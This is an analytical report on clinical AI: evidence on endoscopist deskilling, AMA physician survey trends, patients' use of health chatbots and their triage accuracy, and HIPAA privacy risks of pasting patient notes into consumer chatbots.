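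Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021, which switched on or off automatically depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 physicians had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

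The study does not establish that AI caused the drop, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers had room to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the physicians may have been more rushed. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long each inspection took. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) says that differences between the patients probably still affect the result. She also doubts that the result applies to US physicians, who have a target detection rate of 35%.

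The colonoscopies done with AI are a further reason for doubt. In the second period, physicians found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of colonoscopies before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated AI's benefit because their physicians had become worse at working without it. But a change in patients would explain the figures at least as well, since it would lower detection both with and without AI.

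*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal" and points out that the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. This objection is weaker than it looks, because advanced adenomas are usually larger and easier to see, so less vigilant physicians should miss small ones first.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the physicians may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so they were still practicing, and three months is little time to lose a skill after an average of 27.6 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that physicians who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which physicians' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. The harm to patients would be the same either way, but attention should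 be easier to recover than skill.

### What happened after physicians stopped using AI

A Norwegian trial tested whether any such effect lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the physician found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

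| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced physicians while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The less experienced group's apparent 4-point gain nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for who did each colonoscopy, because three physicians with below-average detection rates did very few in the last phase.

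This is the best evidence so far against lasting deskilling, but it does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced physicians, the data are compatible with a drop from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Also, the Polish physicians were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that deskilling may fade once physicians stop using the tool, which would not help a hospital that plans to keep using it.

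The trial also can't show whether trainees learn less with AI, because it had no comparison group that learned without it. About 17 months passed between the first and last phases for the less experienced group, and physicians at that stage normally improve with practice. Even if they improved, they may have improved less than they would have without AI.

### Learning with AI

The few medical studies that compare trainees with and without AI are fairly encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a retrospective study of six endoscopists, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI did better when they later worked without it. Six people are too few to separate the effect of training from differences in talent. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practiced stitching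 a kidney wound with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert would take. They outperformed the control group on six key measures in a final test without guidance.

Experiments outside medicine have had worse results. Lenharo describes a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about the task, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI improved students' practice work but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A version designed as a tutor avoided most of that harm.

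These results probably differ because AI helps people learn when it guides them through the work and hinders them when it does the work for them. In the suturing study, trainees still had to make every stitch. A resident who asks a language model to summarize the research and draft the care plan is more like the engineers who used the coding assistant. Physicians' concern about trainees is therefore reasonable, although the evidence for it comes mostly from other fields.

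Over-trust in AI is also more dangerous when clinicians lack skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, so the size of the effect does not carry over to practice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that misleading AI explanations made the diagnoses of 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly help.

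### Whether some skills can safely lapse

Some lost skills are not worth saving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues who trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can handle many of those complications. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, similarly argue that physicians who hand a task to a reliable tool can focus on something more useful. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

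No study seems to have measured how physicians perform during a real system outage, but the Polish figures allow a rough estimate for colonoscopy. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8 points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. If both that gain and the Polish loss of 6 points are real, a clinic finds more adenomas overall as long as AI is available at least 43% of the time. An outage of a few days would do little harm, and the clinic could postpone most of the procedures anyway. An emergency department can't postpone treating its patients, so its physicians need to stay competent without AI even if outages are rare.

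The estimate depends much more on AI's benefit than on how often it fails. Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried a detection tool for three months, found no improvement and stopped using it. The experienced physicians in Norway did not benefit either. Where AI adds nothing, no benefit offsets any loss of unaided skill.

Cases unlike those a tool was built for are a harder test, because the tool stays on and nothing warns the physician that it is unreliable in such cases. Colonoscopy has some likely examples. Pedersen and colleagues note that the tool they used may not recognize abnormal tissue in patients with inflammatory bowel disease. In a letter printed alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn about serrated polyps, which AI does less to help physicians find. They fear that physicians will start looking for the AI's markings instead of polyps.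 The Polish researchers agreed that deskilling could be worse for serrated polyps, which their study had not counted.

Mammography offers some direct evidence. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers still had the skill to find many of these cancers, but they often did not use it when the AI flagged nothing.

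A tool can also perform badly overall without its users noticing. According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a maker of electronic records, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Physicians who had lost their own ability to recognize sepsis would have been unable to catch the cases it missed.

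Skills can therefore lapse safely only where a tool's failures are obvious and the work can wait, or where another tool covers the failures, as eventually happened in Chehade's example. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular practice with AI switched off and to measure performance separately with and without it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. Most physicians want more training in AI, but courses alone may not keep them from trusting it too much. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received erroneous AI suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who did not.

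## The patient-physician relationship and patients' own use of AI

Besides clinical skill, patients need a physician's attention during a visit, and they need to trust that the physician is competent and on their side. They also have to be candid about things like drinking or skipped medication, which is easier with someone who has treated them for years. AI could affect trust, attention, candor and continuity differently. For example, software that writes the notes may free a physician to look at the patient, but its microphone may make the patient less willing to mention violence at home.

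The AMA asked physicians how they expected AI to affect "the patient-physician relationship" but did not define the term or separate these effects. In the 2026 survey, 38% expected AI to help the relationship, 34% expected it to do harm, and 28% expected neither.

Other surveys of clinicians have found more pessimism. In the studies reviewed in *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025), 53% to 57% of respondents believed that AI could harm the patient-physician relationship, for example by reducing face-to-face cues and trust in physicians. Part of the gap may come from wording, because agreeing that AI could do harm is easier than predicting that it will.

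The public is more pessimistic about AI's effect on the patient-physician relationship than the physicians in the AMA's survey. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 47% thought AI would make the relationship worse and only 10% thought it would improve it (Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

### The drop since 2024

The share of physicians who expect AI to help the patient-physician relationship rose from 34% in 2023 to 44% in 2024, then fell to 38% in 2026. The share who expect AI to help rose after 2024 in all three of the other areas for which the AMA published a 2026 figure.

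The drop is larger than sampling error would explain. The usual test divides the difference between two percentages by its standard error. With 1,183 answers in 2024 and 1,603 in 2026, the pooled share is 40.5%, and the calculation is

z = 0.06 / √(0.405 × 0.595 × (1/1,183 + 1/1,603)) ≈ 3.2

If physicians' views had not changed and both samples were random, a gap this large would appear about once in 700 tries. Rounding could have turned a five-point gap into a six-point one, but z would still be about 2.7.

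Over the whole period, physicians became slightly more hopeful. The share expecting AI to harm the relationship was 39% in 2023, according to the AMA, and has since fallen by five points, while the "helpful" share has grown by four. The 2024 respondents may have been unusually optimistic, since the ten-point rise in the "helpful" share over 15 months is at least as surprising as the six-point fall that followed.

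The AMA did not explain the drop, so any explanation is conjecture. One possible cause is that the AMA counted partial responses in 2026. At least 440 of the 1,603 physicians who answered this question seem to have quit before the end. For partial responses to explain the whole drop, with those who finished still at 44%, only 22% of those who quit could have expected AI to help, which is far below the result in any wave. Partial responses could therefore explain a point or two of the drop, but probably not all of it.

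Physicians may also have had different technology in mind in 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the most common use of AI was documentation, so physicians asked how AI affects their relationship with patients might have thought mainly of AI scribes. By 2026 many had probably also seen patients who came in with a chatbot's opinion. *Perceptions of, Barriers to, and Facilitators of the Use of AI* (2025), a review of interview studies in primary care, describes professionals' worry that such patients will have unrealistic expectations and that authority over decisions will shift to AI.

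A third possibility is disappointment, if health systems use the time AI saves to schedule more patients. Some of the specialists cited in *Exploring Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Primary Healthcare* (2025), a study of Lithuanian family doctors, fear this will happen. The US clinicians who adopted scribes in the five-hospital study had only half a visit more per week, which is too little for most physicians to notice.

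The AMA could test the second and third explanations with data it already has. If patients' use of chatbots is making physicians more pessimistic about the relationship, the physicians who hear about it most often should be the most pessimistic. If disappointment with AI scribes is the cause, physicians who use them should be more pessimistic than those who don't.

### How people rate physicians who use AI

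Experiments suggest that people think slightly less of a physician who advertises the use of AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) randomly assigned 1,276 US adults to see different versions of an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor. One version did not mention AI, and the others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

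| Average rating | No mention of AI | Administrative AI | Diagnostic AI | Therapeutic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI lowered every rating by a statistically significant amount. The effects were small, between 0.16 and 0.41 standard deviations, and largest for willingness to make an appointment. Even administrative AI made the doctor seem less empathic, although relief from paperwork is supposed to give physicians more time for patients.

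The experiment probably overstates the effect in a real practice. Few physicians advertise their software, so an advertisement that mentions it may seem odd whatever the software is. Reis and colleagues did not test an advertisement mentioning some other technology, so they can't separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of doctors who promote their tools. Their participants also knew nothing else about the doctor.

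Patients seem to care less about the use of AI when they already have a relationship with the physician. In the focus groups described in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), most participants expected to think no less of their own physician for using AI, and some said they would think more of a physician who kept up with new technology. Participants who had known their physicians for a long time trusted them whatever tools they used. Participants were predicting their own reactions in a group discussion, which is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but they were thinking of a real physician.

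People also care whether the physician or AI leads the diagnosis. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026), a survey of 524 US adults, 63% put the most trust in a diagnosis that the physician made alone. Another 27% preferred that the physician make the diagnosis and then consult AI for a second opinion, and 8% preferred that AI go first and the physician check its work. Of all respondents, 81% were very or extremely concerned that future physicians might rely too heavily on AI, and physicians have much the same worry about their trainees.

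Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, describes an experiment in which 3,000 US adults compared pairs of hypothetical visits where AI helped diagnose a rash. The AI's performance had the largest effect on which visit they trusted and chose, and the presence of a clinician also helped. Every visit involved AI, however, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have preferred one without it.

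Patients may trust their physician and still distrust the organization that buys the software. Healio's *Physician enthusiasm for AI on the rise* (2025) quotes the researcher Paige Nong, who found that almost 66% of adults did not trust their health system to use AI responsibly. The AMA's question covers only the relationship with the physician, so it can't measure this difference.

### Attention during visits with an ambient scribe

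Researchers have measured physicians' attention to patients more directly than other parts of the relationship. Besides affecting note-writing time and burnout, ambient scribes might let physicians look at the patient instead of the screen.

Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers sit in on 169 visits with nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital. The clinicians looked directly at the patient for 69.6% of the visit without the scribe and 77.1% with it, a difference of about 50 seconds in an 11-minute visit. Visit length stayed about the same.

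The design favored the scribe. The researchers recruited experienced users, who chose which clinic sessions to do with the scribe, and everyone knew an observer was timing them. Of the 39 patients surveyed after visits with the scribe, 27 agreed that the physician had focused on them more, but they were comparing the visit with their memory of earlier ones.

The Dutch study *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) found less of a difference. It followed 12 general practitioners through 535 visits, first without a scribe and then with one. Patients rated communication about the same with and without the scribe. In interviews, most patients noticed no difference, though some felt they had received more attention. Almost all of the doctors already typed very little during visits, so the scribe could not reduce their typing much. US physicians may have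 more to gain because they spend so much time in electronic records.

The results from routine patient surveys are also mixed. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) found that 82.0% of emergency department patients gave the top score for listening after visits with an AI scribe, compared with 76.6% after other visits. Patients were no more likely to recommend the department, and the researchers caution that staffing and crowding could have influenced the scores. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in patient satisfaction in the medical group it studied. Heavy users of the scribe got somewhat better scores for listening, but the increase could have been due to chance.

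Most patients whose clinicians have used an AI scribe during a visit accept it. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,202 Stanford patients after such visits. About 74% wanted the clinician to use the scribe again and 19% did not. Patients could refuse the scribe beforehand, so the survey leaves out those who disliked the idea most. The researchers also did not ask about trust or communication. Even so, the answers are much more favorable than the ratings people gave a fictitious doctor who used AI for administrative work.

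The effect of scribes on patients' candor is harder to establish. Physicians interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026) thought scribes particularly helped patients with mental health problems, who sometimes take typing as a sign that the doctor isn't listening. But in the Dutch interviews, most doctors and patients thought a recording tool could discourage people from raising subjects such as addiction or domestic violence. Most patients reported no such barrier for themselves, but this is only partly reassuring because someone who hides a problem from a doctor may also hide it from an interviewer.

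One Dutch doctor reported being less inclined to make small talk because the scribe wrote worse summaries when the conversation wandered. Small talk helps physicians get to know patients, and its loss would not show up in a measure of eye contact. None of these studies lasted long enough to measure continuity, such as whether patients stay with a physician for longer.

### How much physicians know about patients' AI use

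In 2026 the AMA asked physicians for the first time about their patients' own use of AI, and 1,180 answered. Thirty percent thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so. Twenty-nine percent said no patient had ever told them.

The AMA's conclusion that there is "substantial unreported activity" is probably true, but comparing 30% with 8% is a poor way to show it. According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults had asked an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. If a physician's patients match that average, only about a third of them have any use to disclose, so the 8% would be low even if every user told the physician.

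The same poll suggests that many of the 30% overestimate their patients' use, unless their patients use chatbots unusually often or the physicians were counting every kind of AI. The 29% who have never heard a patient mention AI are better evidence that patients use it without telling their physicians. Some of these physicians, such as pathologists, may rarely talk to patients, but a physician who sees hundreds of patients a year has almost certainly treated some who had consulted a chatbot. The AMA's figures don't show whether those patients were hiding it or whether nobody asked.

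KFF found that most people who consult chatbots about their health wanted quick advice. Trouble affording or getting care also played a role, particularly for younger adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that people also use them to diagnose themselves and to learn more about lab results, and that nearly all users find the information helpful. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites another KFF poll in which 29% of adults used chatbots for health information at least monthly.

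In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians said that patients' use of general-purpose chatbots for health information or decisions was positive or had no impact. The AMA combined those two answers, so the figure doesn't show how many considered it positive.

### What physicians want patients to use AI for

The AMA also asked physicians how much they wanted patients to use AI for each of nine tasks. The five possible answers ranged from "would never want" to "would definitely want", with "do not have strong feelings" in the middle.

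| Task | Sometimes or definitely want | Never or rarely want | Never want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about medications and side effects | 68% | 17% | 9% |
| General health questions | 64% | 15% | 8% |
| Personalized questions about their own health | 55% | 24% | 14% |
| Reviewing their last visit note | 50% | 22% | 10% |
| Interpreting lab results | 43% | 37% | 21% |
| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 40% | 35% | 21% |
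| Second opinions on diagnosis or treatment | 37% | 40% | 22% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 31% | 46% | 25% |
| Interpreting pathology results | 31% | 49% | 26% |

The AMA's chart shows that about a quarter of physicians would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. The executive summary overstates this share as "nearly half", which is correct only if physicians who chose "rarely" are included. For pathology results, more physicians wanted patients to use AI at least sometimes (31%) than never (26%).

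The AuntMinnie article *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* goes further than the survey, reporting in its opening that nearly half of physicians "strongly oppose" such use "without physician involvement". The AMA's answer options did not include strong opposition, and its published question does not mention physician involvement. The article gives the correct figures two paragraphs later.

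The answers suggest that physicians are comfortable with patients using AI to look up general information, and much less so with using it to judge an individual case. But the tasks are broad, and "questions about medications" could mean asking whether a pill causes drowsiness or whether it is safe to stop taking it. According to Tanatarova, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October 2026. The woman died after tapering off her medication, and the family alleges that the chatbot gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice. The lawsuit concerns the subject on which physicians were most willing to have patients consult AI, though no court has ruled on the claim.

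### How well lay people do with chatbots

Chatbots have extensive medical knowledge, but people without medical training often fail to get correct answers from them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

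When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants with chatbots chose the right next step about as often as the control group, and most people in both groups chose wrongly.

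The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because people left out important symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 participants added more symptoms later. Participants also failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were barely more accurate.

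Patients rarely know which details matter, so physicians ask about them when taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which physicians' diagnoses after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnoses in 66 cases. Chatbots can ask too, and one that did so consistently should narrow the gap that Bean and colleagues found.

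The participants in their experiment were not ill, so the results may not hold for people with real symptoms, who might describe them more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. The three models also date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them with better ones.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems and found better results. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Even the lowest of these rates is worrying for emergencies, though 50 answers are too few to estimate it precisely. The researchers posed the questions themselves, so the test can't show whether the newer models do better with people who leave out information.

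### Health chatbots as products

AI companies have begun to sell medical help as a separate product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026, the month the AMA began its survey. Physicians would have had little experience with ChatGPT Health when they answered the questions about patients' use of AI.

ChatGPT Health has since reached millions of users, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 responses. The tool recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke. But in 52% of the emergency cases, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours.

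This failure differs from the one in the British experiment because the tool had a clinician's full description and still underestimated the danger. In borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation were also about 12 times as high when the description included a relative or friend who played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were toward less urgent care. Families often play down symptoms, so this result is especially relevant to real use.

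The 52% comes from cases that researchers designed as a stress test, so it is not the share of all emergencies that the tool misses. A set with more strokes and fewer subtle cases would have produced a lower figure. The 52% also can't be compared directly with the much lower 8% to 22% for the newer models on breathing problems, because the two tests used different cases.

Some health systems build chatbots into their patient portals. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (2026) describes a trial at UC San Diego of an assistant in MyChart, the website and app where patients see their records. The assistant explains test results and can look up the patient's own data, so it depends less on what the patient remembers to type. The researchers set out to measure whether patients found it usable and satisfying, which is an easier standard to meet than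 whether they understood their results correctly.

### A pathology report that arrives before the call

Of the tasks in the survey, physicians least wanted patients to use AI for pathology results. In a common case, a man has a polyp removed during a colonoscopy. US rules generally require his clinic to release the pathology report to him without delay, so it appears in his portal on Friday evening, though his physician doesn't plan to call until Monday. The report reads "tubular adenoma, negative for high-grade dysplasia". He doesn't understand it, so he pastes it into a chatbot.

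This task is easier for the chatbot than most of those in the British experiment, because the text he pastes is complete and he doesn't have to decide which symptoms to mention. He will learn from a good model that an adenoma is benign and that the pathologist did not see the more advanced changes in this one. That answer is correct and could spare him a weekend of worry.

He then asks when he needs his next colonoscopy. The pathology report alone isn't enough to answer that, because the interval also depends on the number and size of the polyps and whether his bowel was clean enough for a good view. Those details are in the colonoscopy report. A good chatbot would ask for them instead of just giving him a number of years. An assistant inside the portal could look them up if it had access to that report.

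If the report had read "invasive adenocarcinoma" instead, the chatbot could still have correctly explained that he had cancer. But it could not have told him how far the cancer had spread, which usually takes scans and often surgery to establish, so any survival figure it gave would have been close to a guess. He would also have learned the news alone, as he would have by looking up the word himself, but a chatbot makes it easy to keep asking questions that nobody can answer yet.

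The AMA's phrase "interpretation of pathology results" covers everything from translating a term to planning treatment. Physicians who chose "rarely" may have accepted translation but worried about the rest. Surgeons responded well to translation alone in *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT* (2025), in which ChatGPT rewrote prostate pathology reports for patients. They rated the new versions as patient-friendly 77% of the time for biopsies and 95% of the time for prostates removed in surgery. The surgeons were nearly always interested in using the new versions alongside the originals, and 76% of patients were also interested. One readability score improved, but the school grade level needed to read the biopsy reports stayed about the same.

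Many patients would also like a physician to check such explanations. In the full report on the Pew survey, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found that about half or more of US adults were open to AI analyzing and explaining scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the result. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment.

The physician calls on Monday. If the man mentions the chatbot, she can confirm what it got right and correct the date of his next colonoscopy. If he doesn't mention it and she doesn't ask, he may end the call with two different dates and not know which to believe. She could avoid that by asking what he has already read, or by adding a two-sentence explanation to the report before he receives it on Friday.

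## Patient privacy

Patient privacy concerns who may learn what about a patient. Confidentiality is the physician's duty not to pass on what she learns from patients, and security is the protection of records against theft and tampering. Each can fail without the others. A physician who gossips about a patient breaks confidentiality even if the hospital's computers are secure. A patient can also lose privacy without any breach, as when a company lawfully analyzes records the hospital shared with it.

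The AMA asked about "patient privacy" only in general terms, so a physician who fears hackers and one who fears that AI companies will train their models on patients' records would have given the same answer.

### Why opinion has not moved

Privacy is the only one of the ten areas on the AMA's 2026 chart in which more physicians expect AI to do harm than good. The results are almost identical to those of the AMA's 2023 survey.

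| Expected effect of AI on patient privacy | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 15% | 13% |
| Neither | 44% | 46% |
| Harmful | 41% | 41% |
| Number answering | 1,081 | 1,603 |

The 2026 "neither" figure is the percentage left after subtracting the other responses from 100%. The two-point fall in the "helpful" share could be due to chance. Any real change in opinion was small, while the share of physicians using AI nearly doubled.

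The balance is negative partly because most AI tools, even those that shorten paperwork or catch tumors that radiologists missed, can at best leave patients' privacy unchanged. Some tools can improve it, such as software that detects staff snooping in records.

That explains why few physicians expect a benefit, but not why opinion stayed the same as use grew. The most likely reason is that physicians seldom notice a loss of privacy, even one they cause. A physician who uses an AI scribe soon notices whether she is typing less. But if a chatbot company keeps a note she pasted, or one of its employees reads it, she and the patient will probably never find out. Years of using AI may therefore have given physicians little reason to become more or less worried.

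Opposite changes may also have canceled each other out. Some physicians may have been reassured when their hospitals began to provide approved tools, while others became more worried as they saw colleagues using chatbots. The AMA could look for evidence of this by comparing the privacy answers of AI users and non-users. The comparison would be imperfect because physicians who worry less about privacy are probably more willing to start using AI.

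### Institutional and outside tools

In 2026 the AMA also asked physicians how concerned they were about patient privacy when using AI tools. For tools that their institution did not provide or sponsor, 71% were somewhat or very concerned, compared with 42% for tools that it did.

If the same physicians answered both parts of the question, at least 29% were concerned about outside tools but not about institutional ones. The AMA did not publish how many physicians answered, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The question was new, so there are no earlier results to compare.

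Dr. Bernard, a physician quoted by Pierce, warned that AI tools "do not always have enterprise level security". Some could also share patients' data with other developers. Besides the difference in security, US law treats institutional and outside tools differently, even when the software is the same.

### What HIPAA covers

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule covers information that relates to a person's health, care or payment for care and could reasonably identify the person. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says the rule applies whether the information is electronic, on paper or spoken.

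However, the rule applies only to "covered entities" (health plans, billing clearinghouses and nearly all health care providers) and their "business associates", the outside companies that handle patient information for them. The man who pasted his own pathology report into a chatbot did not violate HIPAA, because it does not restrict what patients do with their own information. His physician could have violated it by pasting the same report.

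That would depend largely on whether her clinic had a contract with the chatbot company. Under the regulation reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a covered entity may give patient information to a business associate if it obtains "satisfactory assurance" that the associate will safeguard the information. The law firm FBT Gibbons explains that this assurance must be in writing and that the associate may use the information only to help the covered entity do its work, with a narrow exception for the associate's own management and administration.

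The written contract is called a business associate agreement. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists ten things it must contain, including requirements that the company protect the information, report any unauthorized use or breach, hold its subcontractors to the same limits, and make its books available to federal inspectors. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the information if that is feasible. A company that uses the information in ways the contract does not allow is directly liable for civil and sometimes criminal penalties.

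A consumer chatbot usually comes with no such agreement. The physician has accepted the company's terms of service as a private customer, and the company has made no commitments to her clinic.

### What de-identification achieves

A physician can also try to make the information safe to share by removing whatever identifies the patient. HIPAA recognizes two ways to do this:

- **Safe Harbor:** The covered entity removes 18 kinds of identifiers. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, and any date about the patient that is more exact than a year. It must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the patient.
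- **Expert Determination:** A qualified expert finds that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis.

HIPAA no longer restricts what anyone does with information that has passed either test. A company can share it or train AI on it without asking the patient, unless a contract or another law forbids this. HHS acknowledges that the remaining risk of patients being identified "is not zero".

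Visit notes are especially hard to de-identify because they contain many incidental details. In one HHS example, a record describes the patient as a former president of the state university. Occupation is not one of the 18 identifiers, but the hospital would have to remove it here because it clearly points to one person.

Less striking details can also identify a patient when combined. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated physicians telling a chatbot about a patient one detail at a time, such as age by decade, sex, diagnosis and medication. None of the details was among the 18 identifiers. After each detail, the researchers counted how many of 133,262 synthetic patient records still matched.

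By the end of the simulation, fewer than five records matched the details given for 79.9% of the 5,000 sampled patients, and only one record matched for 64.6%. Patients who fell below five matches typically did so after seven details, or after four when the simulated physician began with the rarest ones.

These results depend on population size. Four matches among 133,262 people would become about 40 in a metropolitan area of 1.3 million with a similar mix of patients. Someone trying to identify the patient would also need the conversation and a database to compare it with. However, the simulated physician revealed at most two diagnoses and one medication, and a real visit note contains much more. Removing the patient's name from a note is therefore worthwhile but doesn't make the note anonymous.

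It is unclear whether a conversation like this violates HIPAA. Each message might pass the Safe Harbor test on its own, but the physician might know that the messages together identify the patient. Weatherhead and colleagues found no enforcement action or HHS guidance that settles the question for chatbots.

### The same note in two chatbots

Suppose a family physician sees a county judge who has epilepsy, has been drinking heavily and has missed several doses of his medication. To prepare a short summary for the neurologist, she copies her visit note, with the judge's name and date of birth, into the chatbot account she uses at home.

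She has disclosed protected information to a company that has no agreement with her clinic, which HIPAA doesn't allow unless the judge authorized it. Nobody has hacked anything, so the clinic's security is intact, but she has breached confidentiality and the judge has lost some privacy.

The company probably stores the conversation. *Bridging the gap* (2025), a paper on using language models safely in health care, warns that public chatbots typically log conversations to improve their models. Models can memorize parts of their training data and reproduce them, so a fragment of the note could in principle reach another user, though this is unlikely for any single note. A more ordinary danger is a breach of the physician's account or the company's servers. No contract would require the company to tell the clinic, which doesn't know the company has the note.

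Everything seems fine to the physician because she has a good summary, the neurologist is grateful, and the judge never hears about the chatbot. Deleting his name and date of birth first would have lowered the risk. But he might still have been identifiable, because the note would describe a judge with epilepsy in a particular county, and a county may have only a few judges.

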